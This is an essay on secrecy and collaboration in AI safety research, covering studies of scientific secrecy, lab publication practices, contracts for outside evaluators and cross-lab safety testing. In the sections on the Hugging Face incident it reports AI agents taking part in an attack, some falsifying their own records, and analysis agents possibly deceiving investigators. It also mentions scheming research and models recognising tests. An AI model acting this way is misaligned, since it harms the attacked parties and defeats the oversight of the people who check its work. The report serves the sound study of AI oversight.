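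Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of promising proteins are lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. They looked at federally funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with over 80% for other scientists. The link between promise and low quality was weaker in these groups, though it should have been just as strong if difficulty were the explanation. In an experiment, Hill and Stein also described hypothetical projects to researchers in several sciences and randomly varied the amount of competition. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

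Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, at a typical cost of $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that such improvements have cost a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for more uncertainty about the cost of each structure.

These results matter for AI safety because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test if the lab keeps the method secret. Partners can reduce the risk of missing something by agreeing on a minimum set of checks at the start, before they know how close their competitors are.

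### Company money and company partners

Fear of being overtaken may make academics more secretive than links with companies do. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared two surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists. In 1966, half of 1,042 respondents felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. In 1998, 26% of 202 respondents did, and among the experimental biologists only 13% did.

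Hong and Walsh found that, in the later survey, secrecy was most strongly associated with concern about being overtaken. Industry funding was also associated with more secrecy, but collaboration with industry was associated with less. This may be because a company that only provides money often treats the university as a subcontractor, while a company that joins in the research also wants to hear from the rest of the field and so has to let its partners talk. Patenting was associated with more secrecy among mathematicians and physicists but not among biologists.

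The survey does not prove that working with a company makes academics more open, because open people may be easier to work with and so find company partners more often. The sample is also small, and the answers are about how safe people felt, not what they disclosed. A frontier lab may be a less tolerant partner than the companies of 1998, because safety researchers often study the product it sells. Still, a university should not assume that taking a company's money without working with it is the more independent choice.

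### Losing access to other people's research

A natural experiment from the First World War gives some idea of the damage when researchers lose access to the best work in their field. The war and a boycott that followed cut off scientists in Germany and its allies from those in Allied countries such as Britain, France and the United States. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations to research from home.

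Scientists more likely left out these citations because they didn't know about the new work than for political reasons, since citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they adjusted for wartime changes in each camp and field.

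Access to the very best papers mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If frontier labs withhold only a few safety papers, but these are among the most important, the harm to outsiders could be much greater than the number of papers suggests.

However, the 30% is not a good estimate for AI safety, because the war and the boycott blocked most new research from whole countries for years, which is much more drastic than a six-month delay at one company. AI researchers also change employers often and take their knowledge with them.

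Another test comes from the Second World War, when the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The orders covered inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them at the end of 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that firms with many secret applications moved their patenting into other areas, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Large firms suffered less. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, apparently because others had missed the chance to build on those inventions.

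An earlier version of the study gives some idea of the size of this effect. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have been secret for up to five years longer. But secrecy also kept information from spreading, as the government wanted. Gross found that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere until the war was over. This is an argument for secrecy where a finding could help someone cause harm.

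Only part of this evidence applies to frontier labs. The wartime firms lost their patent rights as well as their freedom to publish, so they had good reason to move into other areas. A company that chooses secrecy expects to profit from it and has no such reason. The loss of follow-on work by outsiders applies better to labs, since outsiders can't develop an idea they haven't heard of, whoever decided to keep it secret.

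### What frontier labs publish

Google DeepMind reportedly made it harder to publish research in 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's summary, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's partial repost of the report, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

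These accounts cover generative AI research in general, so they don't show how often DeepMind delays safety papers, but some of the research is close to safety work. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, the company held back results in which Google's models performed worse and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If that is accurate, the published comparisons of these companies' models are a biased selection.

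Restrictions can also lead staff to leave a lab. Zeki, which collects data on the movement of AI researchers, found that of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. That is plausible, but the departures could just as well be due to pay or other companies' growth.

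The number of papers a lab publishes is a poor measure of how open it is. One informal count of the research listed on company websites covered 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. A reader pointed out that it had missed Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, which undermined its apparent finding that safety was a shrinking part of Anthropic's output. DeepMind publishes a lot of work on the natural sciences, which lowers the share of its papers that are about safety even if its safety team publishes everything. Nobody outside a lab can calculate what fraction of its research it withholds without knowing how much it has finished.

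### Whether safety research escapes secrecy

Labs sell access to models, not safety papers, so they might seem to have little reason to keep safety research secret. The most detailed evidence is a few years old. Delaney and Guest found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered what each company had to gain from the work. The table lists the five largest topics and summarizes Delaney and Guest's assessment of each.

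| Topic | Papers | Commercial considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | Makes models much more helpful to users |
| Interpretability, or understanding a model's inner workings | 19 | Impresses technical recruits, and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows higher-stakes uses, but publishing details may help attackers |
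| Safety evaluations | 9 | Support a claim that a model is safe, but a failed test can harm the company's reputation |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Limiting them could make autonomous systems less useful |

The study lists three papers on power-seeking and three on making models honest. Its text also gives a total of 17 for interpretability papers, but only 19 fits the overall total of 80. Anthropic wrote 12 of these papers.

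The most common topic, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is also the clearest case of safety research that improves the product. The technique trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A company that finds a better version has the same reason to hide it as it does to hide any other improvement to its models.

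The large number of papers on human feedback doesn't prove that labs share this work freely. Suppose the three companies had completed 100 projects on human feedback and 20 on interpretability. The table would look the same, but they would have published only 31% of their human feedback projects, compared with 95% of their interpretability projects. Delaney and Guest considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish and robustness research especially likely to stay unpublished.

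They also mention reasons for withholding that have nothing to do with competitors. Some results could help people misuse a model or have consequences for national security, and sometimes researchers don't want to write a paper. An outsider who knows only that a result is unpublished can't tell which reason applies.

But publishing also helps a lab attract staff and customers, which raises H in the sharing rule even if no outsider offers advice. This benefit is largest for impressive results that don't reveal how to build a better model, and smallest for results that embarrass the company. A lab that publishes a lot of excellent safety research may therefore still withhold the findings that outsiders most need.

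A shortage of papers can also mean that a company isn't interested. Delaney and Guest found only one paper on deliberately creating a misbehaving model to study it, two on building systems that are safe by design, and none on risks from several AI systems interacting. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in these topics. Their list is now partly out of date, since Anthropic has released an open-source version of one such misbehaving model. But it is still useful for a funder to know whether a lab is hiding work or has never done it. A funder might pay for the release of hidden work, but if the lab has never done the work, the money would be better spent on a university or independent group that will.

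### A study that could measure the effect

None of the studies described above measures how much commercial secrecy reduces joint work in AI safety. A researcher could estimate this from DeepMind's reported embargo, because it applied to some subjects more than others. The researcher would count how many of DeepMind's papers had outside co-authors before and after the embargo began, and compare the change in generative AI papers with the change in papers on other subjects.

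Suppose a lab adopts new secrecy rules for generative AI, and its joint papers on that subject fall from 40 to 28 a year while those on other subjects fall from 30 to 27. If joint papers on generative AI had also fallen by 10%, there would have been 36, so the estimated loss from the new rules is eight joint papers a year. Repeating the comparison at a lab that did not change its rules would help show whether the extra decline happened because outsiders lost interest in the subject.

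The study would need to cover at least two years after the change, because a six-month embargo lowers the number of papers in the first year even if all of them eventually appear. It would also need to classify papers by their content, because researchers might avoid the embargo by not describing their work as generative AI. It should count safety papers separately, although there may be too few at one company to give a precise answer. The study should also look at the outside partners' other work. If they wrote just as many safety papers with someone else, the field may have lost very little even though DeepMind lost some partners because of the rules.

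A lab could run a better test itself. It could take proposals for joint safety projects that its security staff have already cleared, and randomly assign half to a publication review with a two-week limit and the rest to the normal process. After two years, the lab could compare how many projects in each group had started, how many had led to a paper, and how many partners had submitted another proposal.

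This would still miss projects that researchers never propose because they expect the lab to refuse. The only practical way to find these is to ask, which could be done by surveying safety researchers at universities and independent groups about which projects they considered in the past two years, whether they approached a lab, and why any of the projects stopped. The survey should include people who have never worked with a lab. It should also request dates and documents where they exist, since researchers may blame secrecy for projects that failed for other reasons.

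## Setting up a project between a lab and outside researchers

Outside researchers who want to work with a lab have to decide what access their question needs, who will pay, who may publish and who will be an author. They should decide on access first, because it largely determines the rest. For example, a team that reads a lab's internal records will almost certainly have to show the lab its draft, but no permission is needed to publish work that uses only a public model.

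### Choosing the level of access

| Level of access | What a researcher can find out | What the researcher depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How a released model behaves, and how often it fails a given test | Prices, usage limits, and the company keeping the model available |
| Extra interface rights, such as early versions, higher usage limits or weaker safeguards | What the model can do without its protections, and whether a problem existed before release | The lab's choice of versions and dates |
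| Internal data | What models did in training or inside the company, and how staff responded | The lab's selection of records |
| Model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour | How the model produces its answers, and how further training changes it | The lab's security rules, unless it has released the weights openly |
| Staff-like access | How the company trains and monitors its models, including problems that no outsider would have thought to ask about | Office space, equipment and the continued goodwill of staff |

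It usually makes sense for outside researchers to request the lowest level of access that can answer their question, because each additional access right gives the lab another reason to review the paper. A team measuring how often a chatbot invents legal cases can use the public version, but it will probably need internal data to explain why the rate doubled after an update.

When outside researchers work with internal data, the lab usually chooses the sample, a weakness that is easy to overlook. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack, provides an example. During their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample could easily have overstated the share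 of agents that took part. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. Anyone who works with internal data should ask for the search terms as well as the results.

Labs are reluctant to hand over model weights because they can't take back a copied file. Google and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tried running an outside test inside a sealed computing environment instead. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and still required trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's own code in the system, and Google's services helped to verify that the environment was sealed. The protection added an estimated 5% or less to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

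### Paying for the work

A lab can give a project substantial support without paying a fee. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its usual policy. But OpenAI gave the investigators free use of one of its models, and they estimate that their usage over six days was worth about $400,000. Few university groups could have paid for that.

METR can afford to refuse a lab's money. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Smaller groups don't have comparable funding to fall back on. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators and what business model could support them.

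For a university, a reasonable compromise is to take only computing from the lab and pay salaries from a government or foundation grant. The grant should run some months beyond the planned end of the project. If the lab withdraws after an awkward result, the group can still afford to write it up.

### What labs and outsiders have agreed

Early arrangements were informal. According to *Clarifying METR’s auditing role*, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave METR non-public access and computing credits for trial evaluations, but METR wanted formal agreements that committed them to providing access.

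In 2024, Anthropic hired a Redwood Research researcher as a contractor to give him the same access to its models as an employee. He said that he had already done most of the project at Redwood and that the extra access let him run better experiments. The two organisations published the results together. A contractor owes the company duties that an outsider doesn't, so he gained excellent access but gave up some formal independence. When he publicly recommended that other labs offer this kind of access, he noted that Anthropic's communications team had seen the message first.

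Apollo Research worked with OpenAI in 2025 as both a tester and a research partner. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates, and it named Apollo and METR among the organisations it worked with. It describes such testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. However, it said it reported their findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo also published a joint study on training models not to scheme (work covertly against their developers' intentions). Unlike a paragraph in a company's documentation, a joint paper gives the outside partner a public record of its work.

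BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. AISI tested GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent weekly, with access to tools that were not public. Weekly contact lets a lab fix a weakness and the institute test the fix soon afterwards, which is impossible in a single round of testing just before release.

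METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For a later review, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of another report. Readers of these reviews know that someone outside Anthropic has seen the passages withheld from the public.

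Labs have removed material from outsiders' own reports too. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected the conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight. Readers have to take his word that the omissions made no difference, but his list at least tells them what kinds of material were removed.

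### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues published the terms of their investigation of the Hugging Face attack in unusual detail. On 29 July 2026, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI asked for the question of whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that it had, because many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. That finding makes the behaviour look less like a fault in OpenAI's models alone, so it helps readers to know that OpenAI proposed the question.

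The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the final week. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

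The investigators had planned for only two of the six days. OpenAI invited them back to look at more data, and they substantially revised the report each time. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the text. One of those notes is about missing context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

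The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They had more material than three people could read in six days, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the analysis agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception in their output. Using a rival company's model might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its internal records.

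A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive conditions and then taken credit for inviting an independent investigation. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI calls the work a "third-party assessment" and says that it informed the company's own analysis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought that a full inquiry, including one into how training had caused such behaviour, could take weeks or months. METR had enough time in six days to establish what many of the agents did, but not to judge how OpenAI had managed the risk.

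### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Agreeing on the details took longer. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible.

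Anthropic admitted a METR team in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares the terms published by the end of November for four of these and other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
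| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
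| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |

Only METR has reached the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. At the middle level, evaluators get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally.

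Even METR's staff-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or basic design. A student with an openly released model can examine its architecture, so staff-like access is not better than other kinds in every way.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is too flattering, because Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can neither choose them nor end their visits.

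OpenAI's terms are more specific to each project. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as saying that it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

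Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Judging by the published terms, he is right. An employee who notices something odd in one project can ask a colleague about another, while an evaluator with an agreed list of resources may have to negotiate for access first. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which is fair because OpenAI's staff will be the main readers of Goodfire's work. Such work is not independent oversight, though it may be very useful for safety.

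Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with employees. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes an employee's account much less useful when no document supports it.

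Staff may be afraid to talk in any case. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Both had leading roles in writing the joint paper on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI disputed their account, and the public statements don't establish who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator should get a written right to hold such interviews, along with a written promise that the lab will not punish anyone for taking part.

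### Points to settle in the contract

The lab's review needs a fixed time limit, such as 30 days after it receives the draft. If the lab has not replied by then, the researchers should be free to publish. Reviews of later versions should be shorter and cover only the new text. Otherwise, a 60-day review that restarts after each of two revisions takes 180 days.

The contract should also list exactly what the lab may remove. Researchers can fairly easily accept the removal of customer data, legally privileged material and details that would help someone misuse a model. "Confidential information" is much too broad on its own, because nearly everything inside a lab is confidential, including most findings that would embarrass it. The researchers should be able to mark every redaction, explain whether it weakens a conclusion, and publicly disagree with it.

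Someone has to decide when the lab and the outside researchers can't agree on a redaction. In METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the company can insist on a redaction if it falls within a category agreed in advance, and METR can object in public. This works reasonably well for METR because journalists report what it says. A doctoral student's complaint would attract little attention, so a small group should ask for an outside referee whom both sides trust. The referee would read the unredacted draft and rule within two weeks.

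The published paper should disclose who paid for the work, including computing and travel, and who proposed each research question. It should also describe how the lab selected the data and which requests the lab refused. Agreeing on these disclosures at the start avoids a later argument about whether a refusal is confidential.

Outsiders who keep a lab's records may become targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. Leaving the records on the lab's computers is safer, but then the lab could delete them before anyone checks the paper. The contract could require the lab to preserve the exact dataset for five years and let a second outside team examine it if someone challenges the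 results.

Tension over authorship is common but among the easiest to prevent, according to *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025), a guide to joint research in trust and safety. That field studies how people use the internet to harm others. The guide recommends discussing authorship at the beginning, because people from different sectors have different assumptions about who deserves credit.

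The partners could agree that arranging access earns an acknowledgement, while designing or running experiments or writing the paper earns authorship. They should also choose a provisional order of authors and say what would change it, such as one person taking over the main experiment. Including a lab employee as an author may bring the whole paper under the lab's normal approval process. If the findings may be critical of the lab, separate reports can work better. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team wrote separate reports, and the outside team did not see OpenAI's before publication.

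Menking and colleagues also recommend a written plan for what happens if funding fails or an important partner leaves. They suggest revising the agreement whenever the project changes substantially. In AI safety, the plan could sensibly also cover what happens if the lab withdraws the model halfway through the project.

### Public access or a 60-day review

Three university researchers might want to know how often a popular model hides its mistakes from users, and which stage of training causes this. They could measure the frequency through the public interface and publish whatever they find. To study the cause, they would need the lab's training records. The lab might offer these in return for a 60-day review and the right to remove confidential information.

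The researchers value a paper on the frequency at 40 points and one that also explains the cause at 100. They estimate a 90% chance of completing the public project, so its expected value is 0.9 × 40 = 36 points.

The internal project has more ways to fail. They think there is an 80% chance of agreeing a contract and, if they do, an 80% chance of completing the research. They expect a 75% chance of publishing everything important and a 25% chance that redactions will reduce the paper's value to 30 points. The expected value is

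0.8 × 0.8 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 30) = 52.8 points

On these figures, the internal project is therefore the better choice despite the review, unless the chance of publishing everything important falls below about 38%. The estimates are guesses, but the threshold helps the researchers decide what to negotiate. Narrowing the list of permitted redactions could help them far more than cutting the review from 60 days to 45.

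The group could start the public project while the lawyers negotiate, and publish the results even if the negotiations fail. The contract should limit the lab's review to information that came from the lab, so that the lab can't delay the earlier paper.

The 60-day review still matters to people with a deadline. If a doctoral student needs to submit a conference paper in ten months, three months to agree the contract and two for the review leave five for research and writing. The public project would leave all ten. The student might reasonably lead the public paper while someone with a permanent job leads the internal one.

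### Whether access buys favourable findings

Critics of these arrangements worry that researchers will soften their findings to keep their access, or that labs will choose sympathetic partners. The combined evidence could be misleading even if every researcher is honest. Suppose that, in projects like the one above, half of the results are unfavourable to the lab. Researchers can publish everything important in 95% of the favourable cases but only 55% of the unfavourable ones, which gives the 75% average used in the example. Of the papers that appear in full, 63% would be favourable, compared with half of all results.

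The Hugging Face report shows that access does not always lead to flattering findings. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that some falsified parts of their own records. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, so it had less to lose than if the investigators had discovered it. The agreement also excluded the questions on which OpenAI's management might have looked worst. Controlling the questions may well distort the evidence more than changing the text, and it is harder for readers to notice because nothing in the text marks a question that nobody investigated.

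Defenders of access reply that outsiders can't study some of the most serious risks without it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before then, and the danger may depend on how well the company monitors it. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the Hugging Face attack strongly supports it. Most of the agents were running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so even perfect tests of OpenAI's public models would not have covered it.

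Access is necessary to answer some questions, but it is a poor reason to trust the answers. One way to limit a lab's influence is to choose the claims to test before the work begins. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer and publish the result. One claim in Apollo's project at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. A clear claim makes it harder to drop an awkward question later, although the lab still has a say in which claims are tested.

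A funder could check whether working inside a lab biases researchers by paying two teams to study a question that doesn't require inside access, such as how often a released model deceives its users. One team would also have a larger project inside the lab that made the model, and the other would have no relationship with that lab. A single pair of teams would prove little, because their methods and skills might differ. But if the inside teams in several pairs consistently reported fewer problems with the same models, readers would have good reason to discount their other findings too.

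### Working together after the contract

A project can still go badly when its terms are good. Menking and her six co-authors base the advice in their guide on their experience in universities, companies, government and non-profits. They did not compare successful projects with failed ones, so the guide is a useful list of likely problems but can't show which are most common or which remedies work best.

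Differences in the partners' schedules can delay a project. Company research may take weeks or months and often has to fit a product launch, while university research can take years and depends on grants, teaching and conference deadlines. Government researchers also have to consider political calendars and may need official clearance before they publish. Early signs of trouble include a lab contact cancelling several meetings before a launch, or a data request remaining unresolved for a month. The partners can reduce such delays by putting the launch, the conference deadline and every approval on one calendar at the start.

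Partners may also want different things without realising it. A professor may need a paper, a company researcher may need an internal report that changes a product, and a non-profit may need something it can show to lawmakers. Menking and colleagues suggest asking each person how they would measure the project's success. If the company researcher's answer doesn't mention a paper, the professor should find out who at the company wants one. Menking and colleagues also warn that communication tends to decline in long projects, so they recommend regular meetings and a shared record of decisions.

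*Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics experts and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less often than researchers in governance or the social sciences did. One participant said it was hard to connect experts in human-centred AI with people interested in the subject. Junior researchers depended especially heavily on their supervisors. One student, whose adviser mainly wanted better benchmark results, described fitting their own interests into a project that looked like ordinary AI research. A lab that speaks only to the professor may therefore never hear about a problem the student has noticed. Inviting junior researchers to the regular meetings is an easy way to guard against this.

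Universities normally require approval from an ethics board before researchers recruit human participants for experiments, but many companies and non-profits have no such board. Several interviewees said that this prevented these organizations from running such experiments, particularly risky ones. One non-profit manager's solution was to fund student fellowships so that universities could run the studies under their own ethical oversight. The university partner should apply for approval while the lawyers are still negotiating, since both steps can take months.

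Survey respondents also rated obstacles to doing research with human participants on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Lack of collaborators scored 1.7. About 71% of the respondents were academics and only one interviewee worked in industry, so the results provide little evidence about what makes universities difficult partners for a lab. But they suggest that free access to a model may be of limited use to a university group unless someone also pays for the time to study it.

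## Setting up joint safety work between rival labs

Two frontier labs compete for customers, staff and investors, so each has to consider whether joint safety work will help the other get ahead. A university that studies a lab's model has no competing product. But a rival lab can offer things that few universities or independent groups have, such as staff who have trained equally large models and safety tests developed on such models.

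### Why rivals share and why they hold back

Suppose labs A and B have each developed a test that catches a dangerous kind of behaviour. A lab that shares its test loses 3 points, in staff time and competitive advantage, and the other lab gains 5. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B shares | B keeps its test |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| A keeps its test | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

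Whatever B does, A is 3 points better off keeping its test. The same is true for B, so both keep their tests and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 points if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) sees much the same problem in AI development, where competition can push every lab to spend less on safety than it would if all cooperated.

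A contract can solve the problem if it includes a penalty of more than 3 points for withholding a test. Regular exchanges can also solve it. Suppose each lab stops sharing for good once the other withholds something. A lab that withholds gains 5 points now and nothing later, while a lab that keeps sharing gains 2 points in every round. If q is the chance that another round follows, sharing is at least as good as withholding when 2/(1 − q) is at least 5, so q must be at least 60%.

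A lab may also benefit when its rival becomes safer, because a disaster at B could lead to strict new laws for A as well. If avoiding that is worth more than 3 points to A, it should share its test even if it gets nothing back.

Exchanges are harder to arrange when one lab is well ahead. If A's test is worth 5 points to B, but B's is worth only 1 to A, then A loses 2 points by swapping. B would have to add something else, such as computing power. The table also leaves out some risks, such as a rival finding and publishing an embarrassing fault, or a court treating the contact between the companies as collusion.

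### From shared tests to agreed pauses

Felstead lists several ways for labs to work together. The table puts five of them in rough order of how much each lab has to reveal.

| Form of cooperation | What a lab reveals | What the partners gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Which dangers it tests for, and how | Comparable results and less duplicated work |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, and often how it was using the model | A chance to avoid the same mistake |
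| Tests of each other's public models | Weaknesses that its own staff may have missed | A check by people with different methods |
| Pooled computing power | What safety experiments it runs, and how large they are | Faster tests, and help for smaller labs |
| Agreed pauses | How far its unreleased models have progressed, if partners want proof that it has stopped | Time to investigate a danger |

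The order is only approximate, because a full report of an incident with an unreleased model reveals more than a test of a public model, which a rival could buy access to anyway. A lab that knows the questions in a shared test can train its models to pass it, perhaps without meaning to, so partners may want to share the method but withhold some of the questions.

The most detailed plan for a pause that Felstead discusses comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, labs test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models too. They also hold back related research, and resume only after studying the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. A pause helps any competitor that hasn't joined it, so most of the leading labs need to take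 part, while an exchange of tests can start with two.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

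Both labs used the paid developer interface. Each relaxed some of the external filters on requests and replies that would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept their trained tendency to refuse. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to products such as ChatGPT, which can have further instructions and filters.

In Anthropic's largest test, one version of Claude played the users and invented unusual situations. Another version scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model had taken part. Some scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI relied more on fixed sets of difficult prompts. The table gives the main findings.

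| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than the Claude models, while o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble with it |
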